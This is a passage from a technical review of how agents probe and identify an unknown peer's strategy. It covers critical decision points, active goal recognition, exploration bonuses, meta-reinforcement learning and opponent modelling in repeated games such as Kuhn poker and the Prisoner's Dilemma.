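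The car predicts how each type of driver would react by assuming that the driver maximises their reward. Sadigh and colleagues learned a general reward function from recorded driving, then lowered the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. The car adjusts its planned steering and acceleration to make the two predicted reactions more distinct, carries out the start of the plan, and then plans again.

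Planning produced probes that people also use: nudging into the neighbouring lane, braking lightly in front of the other car, or inching into an intersection. In a simulator study, eight people drove either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The probing car assigned a higher probability to the driver's true state than a car that only observed did. When the driver was distracted, the probing car returned to its own lane, braked less sharply, or backed out of the intersection.

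Sadigh and colleagues don't claim that this makes the car drive better overall. They chose λ by experiment, so the method doesn't calculate how much an accurate belief is worth to the car.

### A score for disagreement

In Ghose and colleagues' kitchen and hide-and-seek experiments, the robot looks for what they call critical decision points, states where people with different goals would do different things next. The robot starts with a list of possible goals and, for each goal, a bank of policies that a person pursuing it might follow. One bank might contain several orders for the steps of making an omelette.

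The robot averages the policies in each bank to predict the person's next action. If the bank for goal g contains n policies, the predicted probability of action a in state s after history h is

π̄_g(a | s, h) = (1/n) Σᵢ π_gⁱ(a | s, h).

All goals start out equally likely. When the person acts, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using π̄_g as the probability of that action under goal g.

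The score of a state adds up the disagreement between every pair of goals:

M(s, h) = Σ_{i<j} D(π̄ᵢ, π̄ⱼ).

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. One choice is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose a person has four possible goals, with one policy for each.

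| Goal | Next move in the first state | Next move in the second state |
|---|---|---|
| A | up | right |
| B | right | right |
| C | left | right |
| D | down | right |

In the first state, all six pairs of goals disagree completely, so M = 6 and one observed move would identify the goal. In the second state, every pair agrees, so M = 0 and the person's move gives no information about the goal. Ghose and colleagues score a similar pair of states at 4 and 0 because they count diverging policies instead of adding distances.

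The sum gives every pair of goals equal weight, whatever the robot currently believes. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage over information gain, which they argue can lead a robot to explore states that seem informative only because its belief is uncertain. But equal weighting can also favor a less useful state. Suppose the robot has already ruled out A and B. In one state, the action is up for A, left for B, and right for C and D, so M = 5. In another, it is down for D and right for the rest, so M = 3. The first state scores higher, but only the second can separate C from D.

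### Looking a few moves ahead

The robot can't put a person in a critical decision point directly, so it searches for a sequence of moves likely to lead there. At each turn, its planner does the following:

1. It builds a tree of possible futures to a fixed depth, alternating the robot's moves with the person's predicted responses.
2. It gives the state at the end of each branch a cost, λ₁ × (task cost) + λ₂ × (informativeness cost). The second term is low if the state would be revealing.
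3. It picks the branch with the lowest cost, and the robot makes only the first move on it.
4. The robot observes the person's actual response, updates its belief, and plans again.

This is called receding-horizon planning because the end of the search moves forward with every turn. To keep the search manageable in the kitchen, the robot considers only the five most likely actions at each step and looks four steps ahead, which still gives up to 625 branches.

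### Thirty recipes

The kitchen has 30 possible meals, including variants of oatmeal, parfait, pasta, salad, smoothie and stew. The person and the robot take turns, and both can see everything. The person knows the recipe and moves first.

The task cost in this experiment favours general actions, which fit many recipes. Suppose the person might be making a salad or a stew. The robot helps by fetching the remaining ingredients that both dishes need, but puts nothing in the bowl or the pan. Once no shared steps remain, the person has to add the kale to one or the other, which reveals the dish. This works partly because neither player may wait or repeat an action.

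There are too many valid orders of steps to compare one by one, so Ghose and colleagues trained a transformer on 10,000 action sequences per recipe to estimate the probability of each recipe from the actions so far. It identified the correct recipe in about 84% of held-out test sequences.

The experiments compared the planner with three alternatives. The first was the information-gain method of Sadigh and colleagues, adapted to cooking. The second was Bayesian Delegation (Wu et al., 2021), which infers the most likely recipe from the person's actions and helps with it, without trying to make the person reveal more. The third was an earlier version of critical decision points that ignores what has already happened in the kitchen. A meal takes 18.7 steps on average if nobody makes a mistake, and the table shows how many extra steps each method needed.

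| Method | Simulation, average | Smoothie with a real robot | Parfait with a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with history | 0.70 | 1 | 3 |
| Information-gain maximisation | 7.02 | 7 | 8 |
| Planner without history | 9.46 | 7 | 8 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 | 10 | 10 |

The planner usually made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal, earlier than the others. Ignoring history led the robot to combine steps that no single recipe contains, such as fetching both a glass and the salt.

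These results don't show that the disagreement score is better than information gain. The version without history did worse than information gain in simulation. The full planner also doesn't use the sum M directly in the kitchen. It compares the robot's belief before and after an imagined sequence of moves and favours sequences that change the belief, which is close to what the information-gain method does. Much of the gap between the two methods probably comes from their task terms, which differ more clearly. The information-gain method rewards steps that fit the most likely recipe, while the planner rewards steps that fit many recipes and so are useful even if its guess about the recipe is wrong.

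When Ghose and colleagues removed either the generality term or the information term from the planner, the planner did worse on every measure. With only the generality term, the robot guessed the recipe well but avoided specific steps and wasted time, while with only the information term it guessed poorly.

The simulated cooks followed recipes from the robot's own list. In the two trials with a real robot arm, one of the researchers played the cook and announced each action aloud. Nobody has yet shown that the method saves as many steps with people who don't know how it works.

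### Hide-and-seek

In hide-and-seek, a robot seeker has to catch a hider that is often out of view. The hider follows one of six to eight routes known to the seeker and makes a fixed evasive move whenever it spots the seeker. The seeker can't rely on a complete history, so it calculates the critical decision points for the whole map in advance. It then favours moves that would bring the hider closer to the nearest of these points.

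The seeker first shows itself so that the hider flees towards a critical decision point. The seeker then has to move out of the hider's view. While evading, the hider makes the same kind of move whatever its route, so the seeker can learn little about where it was going. Once the hider no longer sees the seeker, it resumes its route, and its next turn reveals which route it is following.

Ghose and colleagues compared this planner with a seeker that explored at random and one that headed straight for the hider whenever it was visible. All three updated their beliefs in the same way. The planner caught the hider fastest in all four simulated environments. With real robots, over five trials on each of six routes, it took 27 steps on average. The direct chaser took 24 more steps than the planner, and the random explorer took 39 more.

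The chaser did badly partly because it kept entering the hider's view and triggering evasive moves. A seeker that stayed out of sight but ignored critical decision points might have avoided many of those moves, but Ghose and colleagues didn't test one. So it is unclear how much of the advantage came from steering the hider.

Steering should help most where critical decision points are rare. If the candidate strategies differ almost everywhere, passive observation should identify the right one quickly, as Ghose, Lewkowicz and colleagues note in *Planning with Critical Decision Points*, an earlier paper that covers only the hide-and-seek game.

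### Choosing when and where to look

In active goal recognition, the ego agent can't influence its peer but can choose what to observe. Observing takes time away from the ego agent's own work. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) models this problem as planning over beliefs, with the peer's goal as part of the hidden state.

In one example, a person walks along a corridor with 21 doors and waits at one of them until the observer opens it remotely. At each step the observer can work and gain 10 points, look to see where the person is and lose 2 points, or open a door. It gains 100 points if it opens the right door when the person has arrived, and loses 100 if it opens a door otherwise. Looking therefore leaves the observer 12 points worse off than working. In a second example, the observer has to leave its work station to find a person who needs help with the last of four tasks.

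This problem is small enough for a computer to solve almost exactly, so the observer needs no bonus for gathering information. The average returns were as follows.

| Observer | Corridor | Room with four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the person at all times for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |
| Best policy when looking is costly | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Works and ignores the person | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Attends to the person and never works | 68.1 | 53.3 |

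The best policy in the corridor is to work for the first few steps, when the person's position is weak evidence of the destination. The observer then looks, opens the door if the person has stopped, and otherwise goes back to work before looking again. It thus delays gathering information until it can use it. The solver that Amato and Baisero used could not handle versions with more than about 6,000 states.

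*Active Goal Recognition* (Shvo and McIlraith, 2020) eliminates goals by logic instead of assigning them probabilities. In its example, police want to know whether a suspect is leaving the city by plane, train or bus. A drone sees the suspect at the zoo, which is on the best route to the airport but not on the best route to either station, so only the airport remains. This assumes that the suspect takes the best route. If the suspect made a detour past the zoo on the way to the train station, the police would wrongly conclude that the destination was the airport.

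An observer that can act on the world could also make its own guess come true. Shvo and McIlraith point out that the police should not become certain of the suspect's destination by flying the suspect to the airport. They credit Kabanza and colleagues (2010) with the idea of provoking the other agent into revealing its goal, which is closer to what the robot seeker does.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) gives the observer a reward that resembles PACE's bonus. But the observer doesn't know the true goal when it plans its next move, so it uses the expected probability it assigns to that goal, Σ_g b(g)². With two goals, this is 0.5 when the observer considers them equally likely and 0.82 when it considers one 90% likely.

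Zhang and colleagues tested two observers that use the same belief but choose their moves differently. The planner searches ahead for moves that would increase this reward, and the simpler observer heads for the actor's most likely position. On a large grid with the actor starting nearby, the planner identified the right goal in 86% of trials, compared with 80% for the simpler observer. When the actor started far away, the planner's success rate fell to 30% and the simpler observer's fell to 60%. The planner searched only about four steps ahead on the large grid, often too few to reach a position from which it could see the actor.

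### Finding a king and finding a policy

*InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) presents a game without captures that is entirely about locating the opponent's hidden king. On each turn, a player moves one piece and the king, then assigns probabilities to the squares where the opponent's king might be. The player scores the probability given to the correct square. Rooks and bishops see along lines, and pawns block the opponent's view.

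Information gain is easy to calculate here. If a move brings the king into view, no uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, the player rules out the squares that are now visible and rescales the rest. The expected remaining entropy is therefore

q · H(belief over the squares still hidden),

where q is the probability that the king stays hidden. Suppose the king is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. A move that reveals eight of them leaves ½ × 3 = 1.5 bits on average, a gain of 2.5 bits.

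Scouting of this kind requires only a view of squares where the king might be. Probing for a policy also requires a situation in which the ego agent would see different things under different candidate policies. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an observer that can place one monitor on a map to learn which of two destinations an actor is heading for. A monitor on a cell that both routes share will almost certainly detect the actor but won't show which destination it is heading for. A cell on only one of the routes is better, even though the actor may never appear there, because its absence is evidence for the other destination.

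Information about the king's position also goes out of date, because the king moves every turn, whereas a fixed policy stays the same for the whole match. Knowing how the opponent moves still helps a player predict where a hidden king has gone. In Murphy's experiments, agents that predicted the king's position from the history of play scored higher than agents that treated all hidden squares as equally likely. Those predictions came from games between simple agents, and they became less accurate late in matches against an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

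### Where steering fails

All these methods depend on the list of candidate strategies. If the peer follows none of the candidates, the ego agent steers towards states that only distinguish between wrong ones. Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's policy is on the list, that the person makes no mistakes, and that the goal doesn't change. Shvo and McIlraith's elimination method can at least reveal a problem, because an observation that fits no candidate empties the list.

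Even with the right candidates, the planner may not reach the revealing state, either because it lies beyond the planning horizon, as on the large grid, or because the peer does not respond as expected. The general form of Ghose and colleagues' planner predicts the person's responses from the currently most likely goal, so a wrong early guess can prevent the planner from reaching the state that would correct it.

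Reaching the state may also lose more reward than the information later brings in. In Kuhn poker, the cautious and stubborn types differ only when they face a bet while holding the Queen. The disagreement score is 0.6 there and zero everywhere else, so it identifies the right probe, but it doesn't account for how many hands remain. With fixed weights, the planner could therefore make a losing bluff near the end of a match, when there is no time to profit from the result. A planner that solves for total reward, as Amato and Baisero's does, avoids this mistake but can handle only small problems.

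Finally, the score M compares what the peer would do under each candidate, but the ego agent may not observe the difference. In the earlier example, the two candidates raise with opposite cards, which are equally likely and stay hidden. The candidates choose different actions whichever card the peer holds, so both states get the highest possible score, but the ego agent sees a raise half the time from either candidate. Comparing the distributions of the ego agent's observations, as Ganzfried's theorem does, gives the correct score of zero.

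The robot seeker has a milder version of this problem, because it updates its belief only when the hider is visible. It therefore ignores an empty corridor, even when that is evidence against the routes that would have taken the hider there. Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of updating beliefs on the same sequences of observations. The one that treated failures to see the actor as evidence did better in every setting they tested.

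## How this differs from exploration used to train a policy

In reinforcement learning, exploration usually means trying unfamiliar actions during training to find a good policy. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier curiosity rewards and multi-agent exploration methods have this purpose, while PACE explores during play to identify its peer.

| | Exploration in training | Probing a peer |
|---|---|---|
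| What is unknown | The game, or how to play it well | How this particular peer plays |
| When it happens | Before the agent plays for real | During the match |
| What it costs | Training reward, which nobody counts | Reward that counts towards the result |
| What remains afterwards | A policy with fixed network weights | A belief about one peer |
| When it stops | When training ends or the exploration rate reaches zero | When the agent can no longer expect to earn back the cost |

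A program that trains on Kuhn poker can lose a million chips to bad bluffs and still end up with an excellent policy, which it can use against every later opponent. In a 200-hand match, each losing bluff lowers the agent's final score. What the bluff teaches it about its opponent is of little use after the match, because the next opponent may have different habits.

### When losses don't count

Martin and Sandholm (2020), in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, study a problem that is nearly the opposite of peer adaptation. A program can use a simulator of a two-player zero-sum game but doesn't know the payoffs. For a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the actions of both players and observes the results. The rewards in these episodes are fictional. The program then recommends a strategy σ̂₁ for player 1, and its score is the regret

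max_σ₁ min_σ₂ u(σ₁, σ₂) − min_σ₂ u(σ̂₁, σ₂),

where u is player 1's average payoff. The first term is the most that player 1 could guarantee against any opponent, and the second is what the recommended strategy guarantees. The program has no peer to identify, because it controls both sides while it learns, and the score assumes the worst possible opponent afterwards.

Martin and Sandholm compared several ways of choosing what to try. A greedy explorer, which played the strategies that currently looked best for both players, did well at first but then got stuck with a flawed recommendation. Greedy exploration can therefore get stuck even when exploring doesn't reduce reward. Choosing actions at random eventually did better than the greedy explorer. The best methods were Thompson sampling, which draws one possible game from the current belief and plays its equilibrium, and Bayes-UCB, which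 favours strategies that could plausibly be very good.

Even if this process produced a perfect policy, probing the peer could still improve on it. In Kuhn poker, the perfect result would be one of player 1's equilibrium policies, which lose 1/18 of a chip per hand against any peer that avoids dominated moves. The best response to the peer in the greedy trap wins 0.217 chips per hand.

### Random actions and novelty bonuses

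The simplest way to explore in training is to add random noise. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. Training programs often start with a large ε and reduce it over time.

An agent that explores by adding random noise rarely makes a long sequence of correct moves. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Loftin, Saha and colleagues, 2021) uses a test grid in which the agent must move right 19 times in a row to reach its goal. An agent that chooses left or right at random succeeds about once in 524,000 attempts.

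Noise is also a slow way to probe a peer. If the Kuhn player that never bets acts randomly 10% of the time, it will bet 5% of the time. In 200 hands, its peer will face a bet while holding the Queen about three times, compared with 33 times if the ego agent bluffed with every Jack. The noise also makes the ego agent call bets with the Jack. This loses a chip and reveals nothing, because a peer that bets in that situation always has the King.

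A novelty bonus directs exploration towards unfamiliar states. In a small game, the training program can count how often the agent has visited each state s and add a bonus such as 1/√n(s) to the reward, where n(s) is the count. In a large game, the agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so the program needs another measure of familiarity. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measure it as follows:

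1. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a vector.
2. A second network trains on the agent's observations to reproduce those vectors.
3. The bonus is the squared error of the second network, which tends to be large for observations unlike those it has trained on.

Burda and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Most of their experiments used about two billion frames of play, more than any agent could gather about a peer during a match. Researchers are still developing the method. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), for example, replaces the fixed target vectors with samples from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent.

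Earlier exploration bonuses often rewarded errors in predicting the next observation. Burda and colleagues explain that such errors can come from a lack of data, but also from randomness, an inadequate model or poor training. Randomness causes the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent keeps watching static because it can never predict the next image. A peer that bluffs at random half the time can have the same effect, because the agent can't predict its next move even after learning the rate. Random network distillation avoids this problem because its target depends only on the current observation, but it measures whether an observation is familiar, which doesn't show whether the agent has learned its peer's policy.

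### A familiar doorway and a new peer

A simple game shows why novelty and information about a peer can differ. An ego agent and a peer carry boxes through a house with ten storerooms and one narrow doorway. The ego agent meets a new peer in each match, who is equally likely to be polite or impatient. Both types behave the same way in the storerooms, but at the doorway a polite peer steps aside 80% of the time and an impatient one 20%.

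With a bonus of 1/√n, visiting each storeroom once earns 10 points, while going through the doorway ten times earns about 5. The agent therefore earns more by touring the storerooms, but its belief about the peer stays at 50%. A single encounter at the doorway would move that belief to 80% or 20%.

The bonus for visiting the doorway also shrinks to 0.01 points after 10,000 visits in training, even though the agent knows nothing about the next peer it will meet there. Restarting the counts for every match would not solve this, because the first visit to the doorway would then earn the same bonus as the first visit to any storeroom.

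### States that rational players would avoid

Loftin and colleagues found that seeking novelty can waste effort even when the only aim is to train a good policy. They studied optimistic algorithms, which treat anything untried as potentially high in reward. In a zero-sum game, these algorithms can treat an unknown outcome as good for both players, which is impossible.

Their example is a zero-sum version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows the row player's payoff, and the column player receives the opposite.

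| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | x | −0.5 |
| **Row defects** | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose the learner has tried every combination of actions except joint cooperation, so x is unknown. An optimistic algorithm tries joint cooperation because it assumes both players would receive 1. But the row player would cooperate only if x were at least 0.5, and the column player only if x were at most −0.5. Joint defection is therefore the equilibrium for any x, so the learner doesn't need to know x.

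The waste grows in larger games. In another test, the first player chooses one of many difficult tasks. All but one are decoys, on which the second player can end the game in a tie. Optimistic algorithms tried to solve every task, so the number of episodes they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. Loftin and colleagues' algorithms explore replies to the strongest opposing strategy found so far, and the number of decoys hardly affected them. With 50 decoys, they learned faster than the optimistic algorithms did with 10.

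However, a state that is irrelevant to equilibrium play may matter against a particular peer. If the column player always cooperates, the row player earns 0.5 by defecting and x by cooperating, so the best response depends on x. Equilibrium training can skip the outcome that pays x because a rational opponent would never allow it, but the ego agent may be looking for such mistakes. Loftin and colleagues consider only fully observable games.

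### Exploring as a team

Independent random actions work especially badly in a team, because a good plan may require several agents to change their behaviour together. *MAVEN* (Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) identifies a further problem in QMIX, a popular method for training teams. QMIX estimates the value of each agent's actions separately and combines the estimates so that a higher value for one agent never lowers the team's value. It therefore can't represent a game in which the best action for one agent depends on what another does. In one such game, QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action at 6.08 instead of 10.4, and that of a worse one at 11.87 instead of 10. The paper also proves that more random exploration can make QMIX less likely to learn the best action.

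Their alternative, MAVEN, makes the team commit to one way of playing for a whole episode:

1. At the start of the episode, a high-level policy draws a value z that all the agents share.
2. Every agent's choices depend on z until the episode ends, so the team explores together.
3. Training rewards the high-level policy for choosing values of z that lead to high returns.
4. A second training objective increases the mutual information between z and the team's behaviour, so that different values produce recognisably different ways of playing.

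In a ten-step game where the team had to follow the right path from start to finish, MAVEN learned the optimal policy, worth 13 points, while QMIX learned one worth 10.

MAVEN and PACE both use mutual information and train a network to guess a label from the record of play. In MAVEN, the label is z, which the team chooses and every member knows, and the objective makes the team's behaviour more varied. MAVEN's agents train together, so they don't need to work out what an unfamiliar agent is doing. In PACE, the label is the identity of a peer that the agent can't control.

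CERMIC, which Pan, Liu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Wonder Wins Ways*, does make inferences about other agents. It is an addition to standard team training for agents that can't communicate and see only part of the game. It works in four steps:

1. Each agent keeps a graph of the other agents it has detected, with a prediction of each one's state and their relative positions.
2. A neural network turns the graph into a summary of what the others seem to intend.
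3. Another part of CERMIC compresses the agent's state and action into a short code that can still predict the next state. The summary of intentions adjusts this compression, which helps to filter out events that are merely unpredictable.
4. The agent receives a bonus for experiences that would teach CERMIC the most.

In its ideal form, the bonus is the square root of

D( p(Θ | D_m, new experience) ‖ p(Θ | D_m) ),

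where Θ stands for CERMIC's parameters, D_m for recent experience and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Pan and colleagues use an approximation that a computer can calculate. CERMIC also gives the inferred intentions less weight when they fit poorly with earlier inferences and the latest reward, as they often do early in training.

One of two versions of CERMIC had the best or tied-best score on 12 of 15 tasks with sparse rewards. Its advantage was largest in social dilemmas and similar games, where rewards depend heavily on how the agents interact. It sometimes learned slowly at first because it had to learn to infer intentions from scratch, and starting with a trained intention model sped it up.

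CERMIC's bonus still serves training because it rewards experiences that improve a general model. Pan and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear setting, the bonus fades as uncertainty about the game falls. An agent that already has a good model of polite and impatient peers would have little to add to that model at the doorway, but it would still have to find out which type it was facing. Pan and colleagues measured rewards and win rates, not how well an agent identifies an unfamiliar partner.

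### Training an agent to explore

An agent that has to learn to probe needs both kinds of exploration. During training, it must try different policies until it finds one that probes its peers during play. As in the walled kitchen, neither probing nor using the information it reveals increases the agent's reward until the agent has learned to do both. PACE's temporary bonus is one way to address this problem, which also arises when the agent must identify an unknown task instead of a peer's policy.

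Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from its own record of play, usually without changing its weights. In *VariBAD*, Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019) train such an agent using an encoder, a decoder and a policy that receives the encoder's belief, the same three parts later used in MeLIBA. VariBAD's belief is about the task instead of a peer, so its decoder learns to predict past and future states and rewards. The agent is trained to maximize its total reward, including what it earns while the task is still unknown.

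In a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal, VariBAD learned to search the squares systematically and return to the goal in later episodes. By the third episode, it performed as well as an agent given the goal's location. Posterior sampling, which repeatedly guesses a location and walks straight there, needed six episodes because it kept revisiting squares.

The agent gives up little reward by searching this grid, because it has no other way to earn points. Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that when exploring means giving up a reliable reward, training may teach the agent to stop exploring before it has learned to use what it finds. One of their tests is a slot-machine problem in which the first machine is always better than average but usually not the best. The average total rewards in this and two other games were as follows.

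| Method | Slot machines | Dark Treasure Rooms | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| HyperX | – | −0.2 | 0.07 |

HyperX adds a novelty bonus that fades to zero during training, as PACE's identification bonus does. Norman and Clune argue that this helps when rewards are hard to find, but that the agent can still learn from the ordinary reward not to explore.

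First-Explore trains two policies, one to maximize reward in the next episode and the other only to gather information that helps the first. After training, the program tests how many episodes of exploration give the highest total reward. This resembles the two-phase approach that Hoehn and colleagues tested in Kuhn poker, except that the agent learns how to explore. It has a similar weakness, because the exploring policy ignores its losses and may choose a probe that loses more than another that would reveal as much.

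Language models can learn to explore in a similar way. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that had up to three attempts at the same task and wrote a reflection after each failure. The reward for an attempt included the rewards from later attempts, reduced by 40% for each attempt in between. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this raised success rates by 11 percentage points in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop.

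### Learning what to look for

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same circular problem with an even simpler game. In the first episode, one of several actions reveals which action will earn 1 point in the second. If there are eight actions, an untrained agent chooses at random in the second episode and earns 1/8 of a point on average, whether or not it has seen the answer. The revealing action therefore looks no better than the others. If taking it also lost the agent 0.2 points, it would look worse until the agent used the answer correctly at least 32.5% of the time.

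Liu and colleagues' method, DREAM, breaks the circle by giving each training task an identity label:

1. One policy learns to perform each task using a code computed from the label, so it doesn't have to explore first. A penalty on the information in the code removes details that don't help, such as the colour of a kitchen's walls.
2. A second policy learns to explore. At each step, its reward is the improvement in a decoder's ability to recover the code from the record of play, minus a small cost for time.
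3. In a new task, where the label is unavailable, the agent explores for one episode. The decoder then estimates the code, and the first policy uses it.

In one test, coloured buses led to places near possible goals, while grey buses led elsewhere. The destinations of both changed from task to task. DREAM learned to ride the coloured buses and ignore the grey ones. When Liu and colleagues added a map of the coloured buses' destinations, DREAM learned to read the map instead. Two methods that trained exploration and exploitation together did no better than an agent that didn't explore.

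DREAM's compressed code could also help with a weakness of PACE, whose bonus rewards telling apart peers that call for the same response. If one policy first learned to play against each training peer given that peer's label, DREAM's compression penalty would tend to remove differences between peers that don't affect the response. The probing policy would then earn a reward only for finding out what affects the response. Ma and colleagues did not compare PACE with a method of this kind.

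DREAM does not weigh the losses from probing against the benefits, because rewards in its exploration episode don't count. In a poker match where every hand counts, it could lose far more chips gathering information than the information would help it win. VariBAD's objective includes those losses, but its training may fail to learn to probe.

Replacing an unknown task with an unknown peer also changes how much a single observation reveals. In VariBAD's grid, finding a square empty rules it out for the rest of the task, and DREAM's map shows the destinations at once. But a peer's policy is usually a set of probabilities, so a single move seldom identifies it. A peer that usually calls with the Queen will sometimes fold it, so the ego agent may need to repeat the probe.

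An agent could treat the peer as part of the task and learn a belief about future states and rewards, as VariBAD does. But that belief wouldn't separate the peer's habits from other causes of the same events, such as the shuffle of the cards. Zintgraf and colleagues therefore designed MeLIBA to predict the peer's actions. A peer may also respond to the agent's exploration, whereas a hidden goal stays in place while the agent searches for it.

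## Peers that react, change or punish

The calculations so far assume that the peer follows the same policy whatever the ego agent does. But a peer that remembers earlier rounds may change how it plays in response to a probe. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's framework allows for this influence, which can matter more than anything else in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma match.

### A defection the agent cannot take back

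In each of N rounds, the ego agent and its peer choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The ego agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | Peer cooperates | Peer defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ego agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Ego agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

The peer is one of two types. One always cooperates, and the other plays grim trigger, which means it cooperates until the ego agent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. Both players see every move, so only the peer's type is hidden.

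As long as the ego agent cooperates, both types of peer cooperate too, so the probability p that the peer is the unconditional cooperator never changes. If the ego agent defects, it learns the peer's type one round later, but by then the information is useless because defecting is the best response both to a peer that always cooperates and to one that will never cooperate again.

The ego agent therefore only has to decide when to defect for the first time. If it waits until the last round, when the peer can no longer punish it, it earns 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2 against either type. If it defects from the start, it earns 5N against the unconditional cooperator and 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4 against grim trigger. Defecting at once is better if

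5N·p + (N + 4)(1 − p) > 3N + 2,

which simplifies to 4p(N − 1) > 2(N − 1), or p > 1/2. The number of rounds cancels out. Compared with waiting, defecting at once gains 2(N − 1) points if the peer is the unconditional cooperator and loses the same amount if it isn't, so a longer match raises both stakes equally.

In a 100-round match with p = 0.4, waiting earns 302 points and defecting at once earns 262 on average. An agent that knew the peer's type in advance would earn 381, so the information is worth 79 points, but the agent can't get it without destroying its value. A bluff in Kuhn poker is different because the fixed peer doesn't change its play in response. The loss from the bluff doesn't depend on the match's length, while the benefit grows with the number of hands left.

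A peer that reacts but forgives is much closer to the Kuhn case. Suppose the second type plays tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the ego agent's previous move. The ego agent can defect in round 1, cooperate in round 2 while it watches the response, and then play the best response to the type it has identified. Against tit-for-tat, this earns 3N + 1, only one point less than waiting. Against the unconditional cooperator, it earns 5N − 2, a gain of 2N − 4. Probing is worthwhile if p is above 1/(2N − 3), which is about 6% for 10 rounds and 0.5% for 100.

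### Opponents as automata

The finite automata that Carmel and Markovitch use as models can represent all three of these opponents. An automaton's current state determines its move, and its next state depends on what the ego agent does. The unconditional cooperator needs one state. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger each need two, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit-for-tat returns to the cooperating state when the ego agent cooperates, but grim trigger never leaves the defecting state.

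The ego agent can calculate its best strategy against any given automaton. However, a record of mutual cooperation fits all three automata equally well. An agent that kept only the simplest one would conclude that it could defect safely.

*How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) replaced the single model with a probability distribution over several models, all consistent with the opponent's past behaviour. The agent looks ahead and values each action by its long-run effect on the agent's payoff and knowledge of the opponent. In the example above, the agent would simulate a defection against each automaton, find that one never returns to cooperation, and weight that loss by the automaton's probability. At p = 0.4, the agent would keep cooperating.

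In the 1997 experiments, Carmel and Markovitch found that their model-based learner did better than non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learning agents, and that exploration improved its performance significantly. In their 1998 experiments, lookahead did better than other ways of exploring. They published a longer article, *Exploration Strategies for Model-based Learning in Multi-agent Systems*, in 1999. The results support planning for an opponent's reactions, but they come from a game where every move is visible and the opponent's whole strategy fits into a small automaton.

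### Opponents with bounded memory

The CMLeS algorithm in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2010) requires only an upper limit K_max on how many past rounds the opponent's choices depend on, rather than a list of candidate strategies. If the opponent's true memory is K rounds, the last K rounds determine the probabilities of its next move. The ego agent can then treat those rounds as the state of an ordinary single-agent problem, where its own moves help determine the next state.

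CMLeS begins by playing an equilibrium strategy and testing whether the other agents behave like copies of itself. If they don't, it repeats three steps:

1. For each k from 0 to K_max, it records how often the opponent chose each action after each sequence of k rounds.
2. It estimates the opponent's memory by comparing the model for each k with the one for k + 1. If k is at least K, looking one round further back shouldn't change the predictions except by chance. The algorithm allows for differences up to √((2/v)·ln(4/ρ)), where v is the number of times it has seen the longer sequence and ρ is a small probability of error. It picks the smallest k from which all the remaining models agree within this margin.
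3. It chooses its next move with R-Max, a reinforcement learning algorithm that assumes actions it has rarely tried pay the maximum, and so tries them.

The exploration needed depends on the opponent's actual memory length rather than on the upper limit, K_max. An earlier algorithm, PCM(A), has to visit every possible sequence of K_max rounds many times. With three players, two actions each and K_max = 10, there are about a billion such sequences.

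Chakraborty and Stone prove that, with high probability, CMLeS comes close to the best average payoff available against an opponent with bounded memory. The number of rounds this takes is polynomial in several quantities, including the number of possible K-round sequences, which grows exponentially with K. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where the opponents punished any defection in the last five rounds, CMLeS took about 2,000 steps to work out their memory and 16,000 to play almost optimally. When the opponents played randomly half the time, it took about 30,000. A match of a few hundred rounds would end long before CMLeS learned to play almost optimally.

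The guarantee doesn't cover grim trigger. Chakraborty and Stone point out that an agent can detect this strategy only by defecting, which rules out mutual cooperation from then on, so they exclude opponents whose reactions make the best outcome permanently unreachable. A limit on memory alone wouldn't exclude grim trigger, because it needs to remember only one round. Its own latest defection is enough to make it defect again.

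CMLeS also guarantees a payoff close to its security value, the most an agent can be sure of earning whatever the others do. The original version could settle on a bad model and fall below this level. The corrected version checks its average payoff at intervals and, if it has fallen too low, plays the safe strategy until it has made up the difference. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the security value is 1 point a round, the same as an agent earns while grim trigger punishes it, so an agent could lose the benefits of cooperation forever and still meet the guarantee.

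### Noticing that the partner has changed

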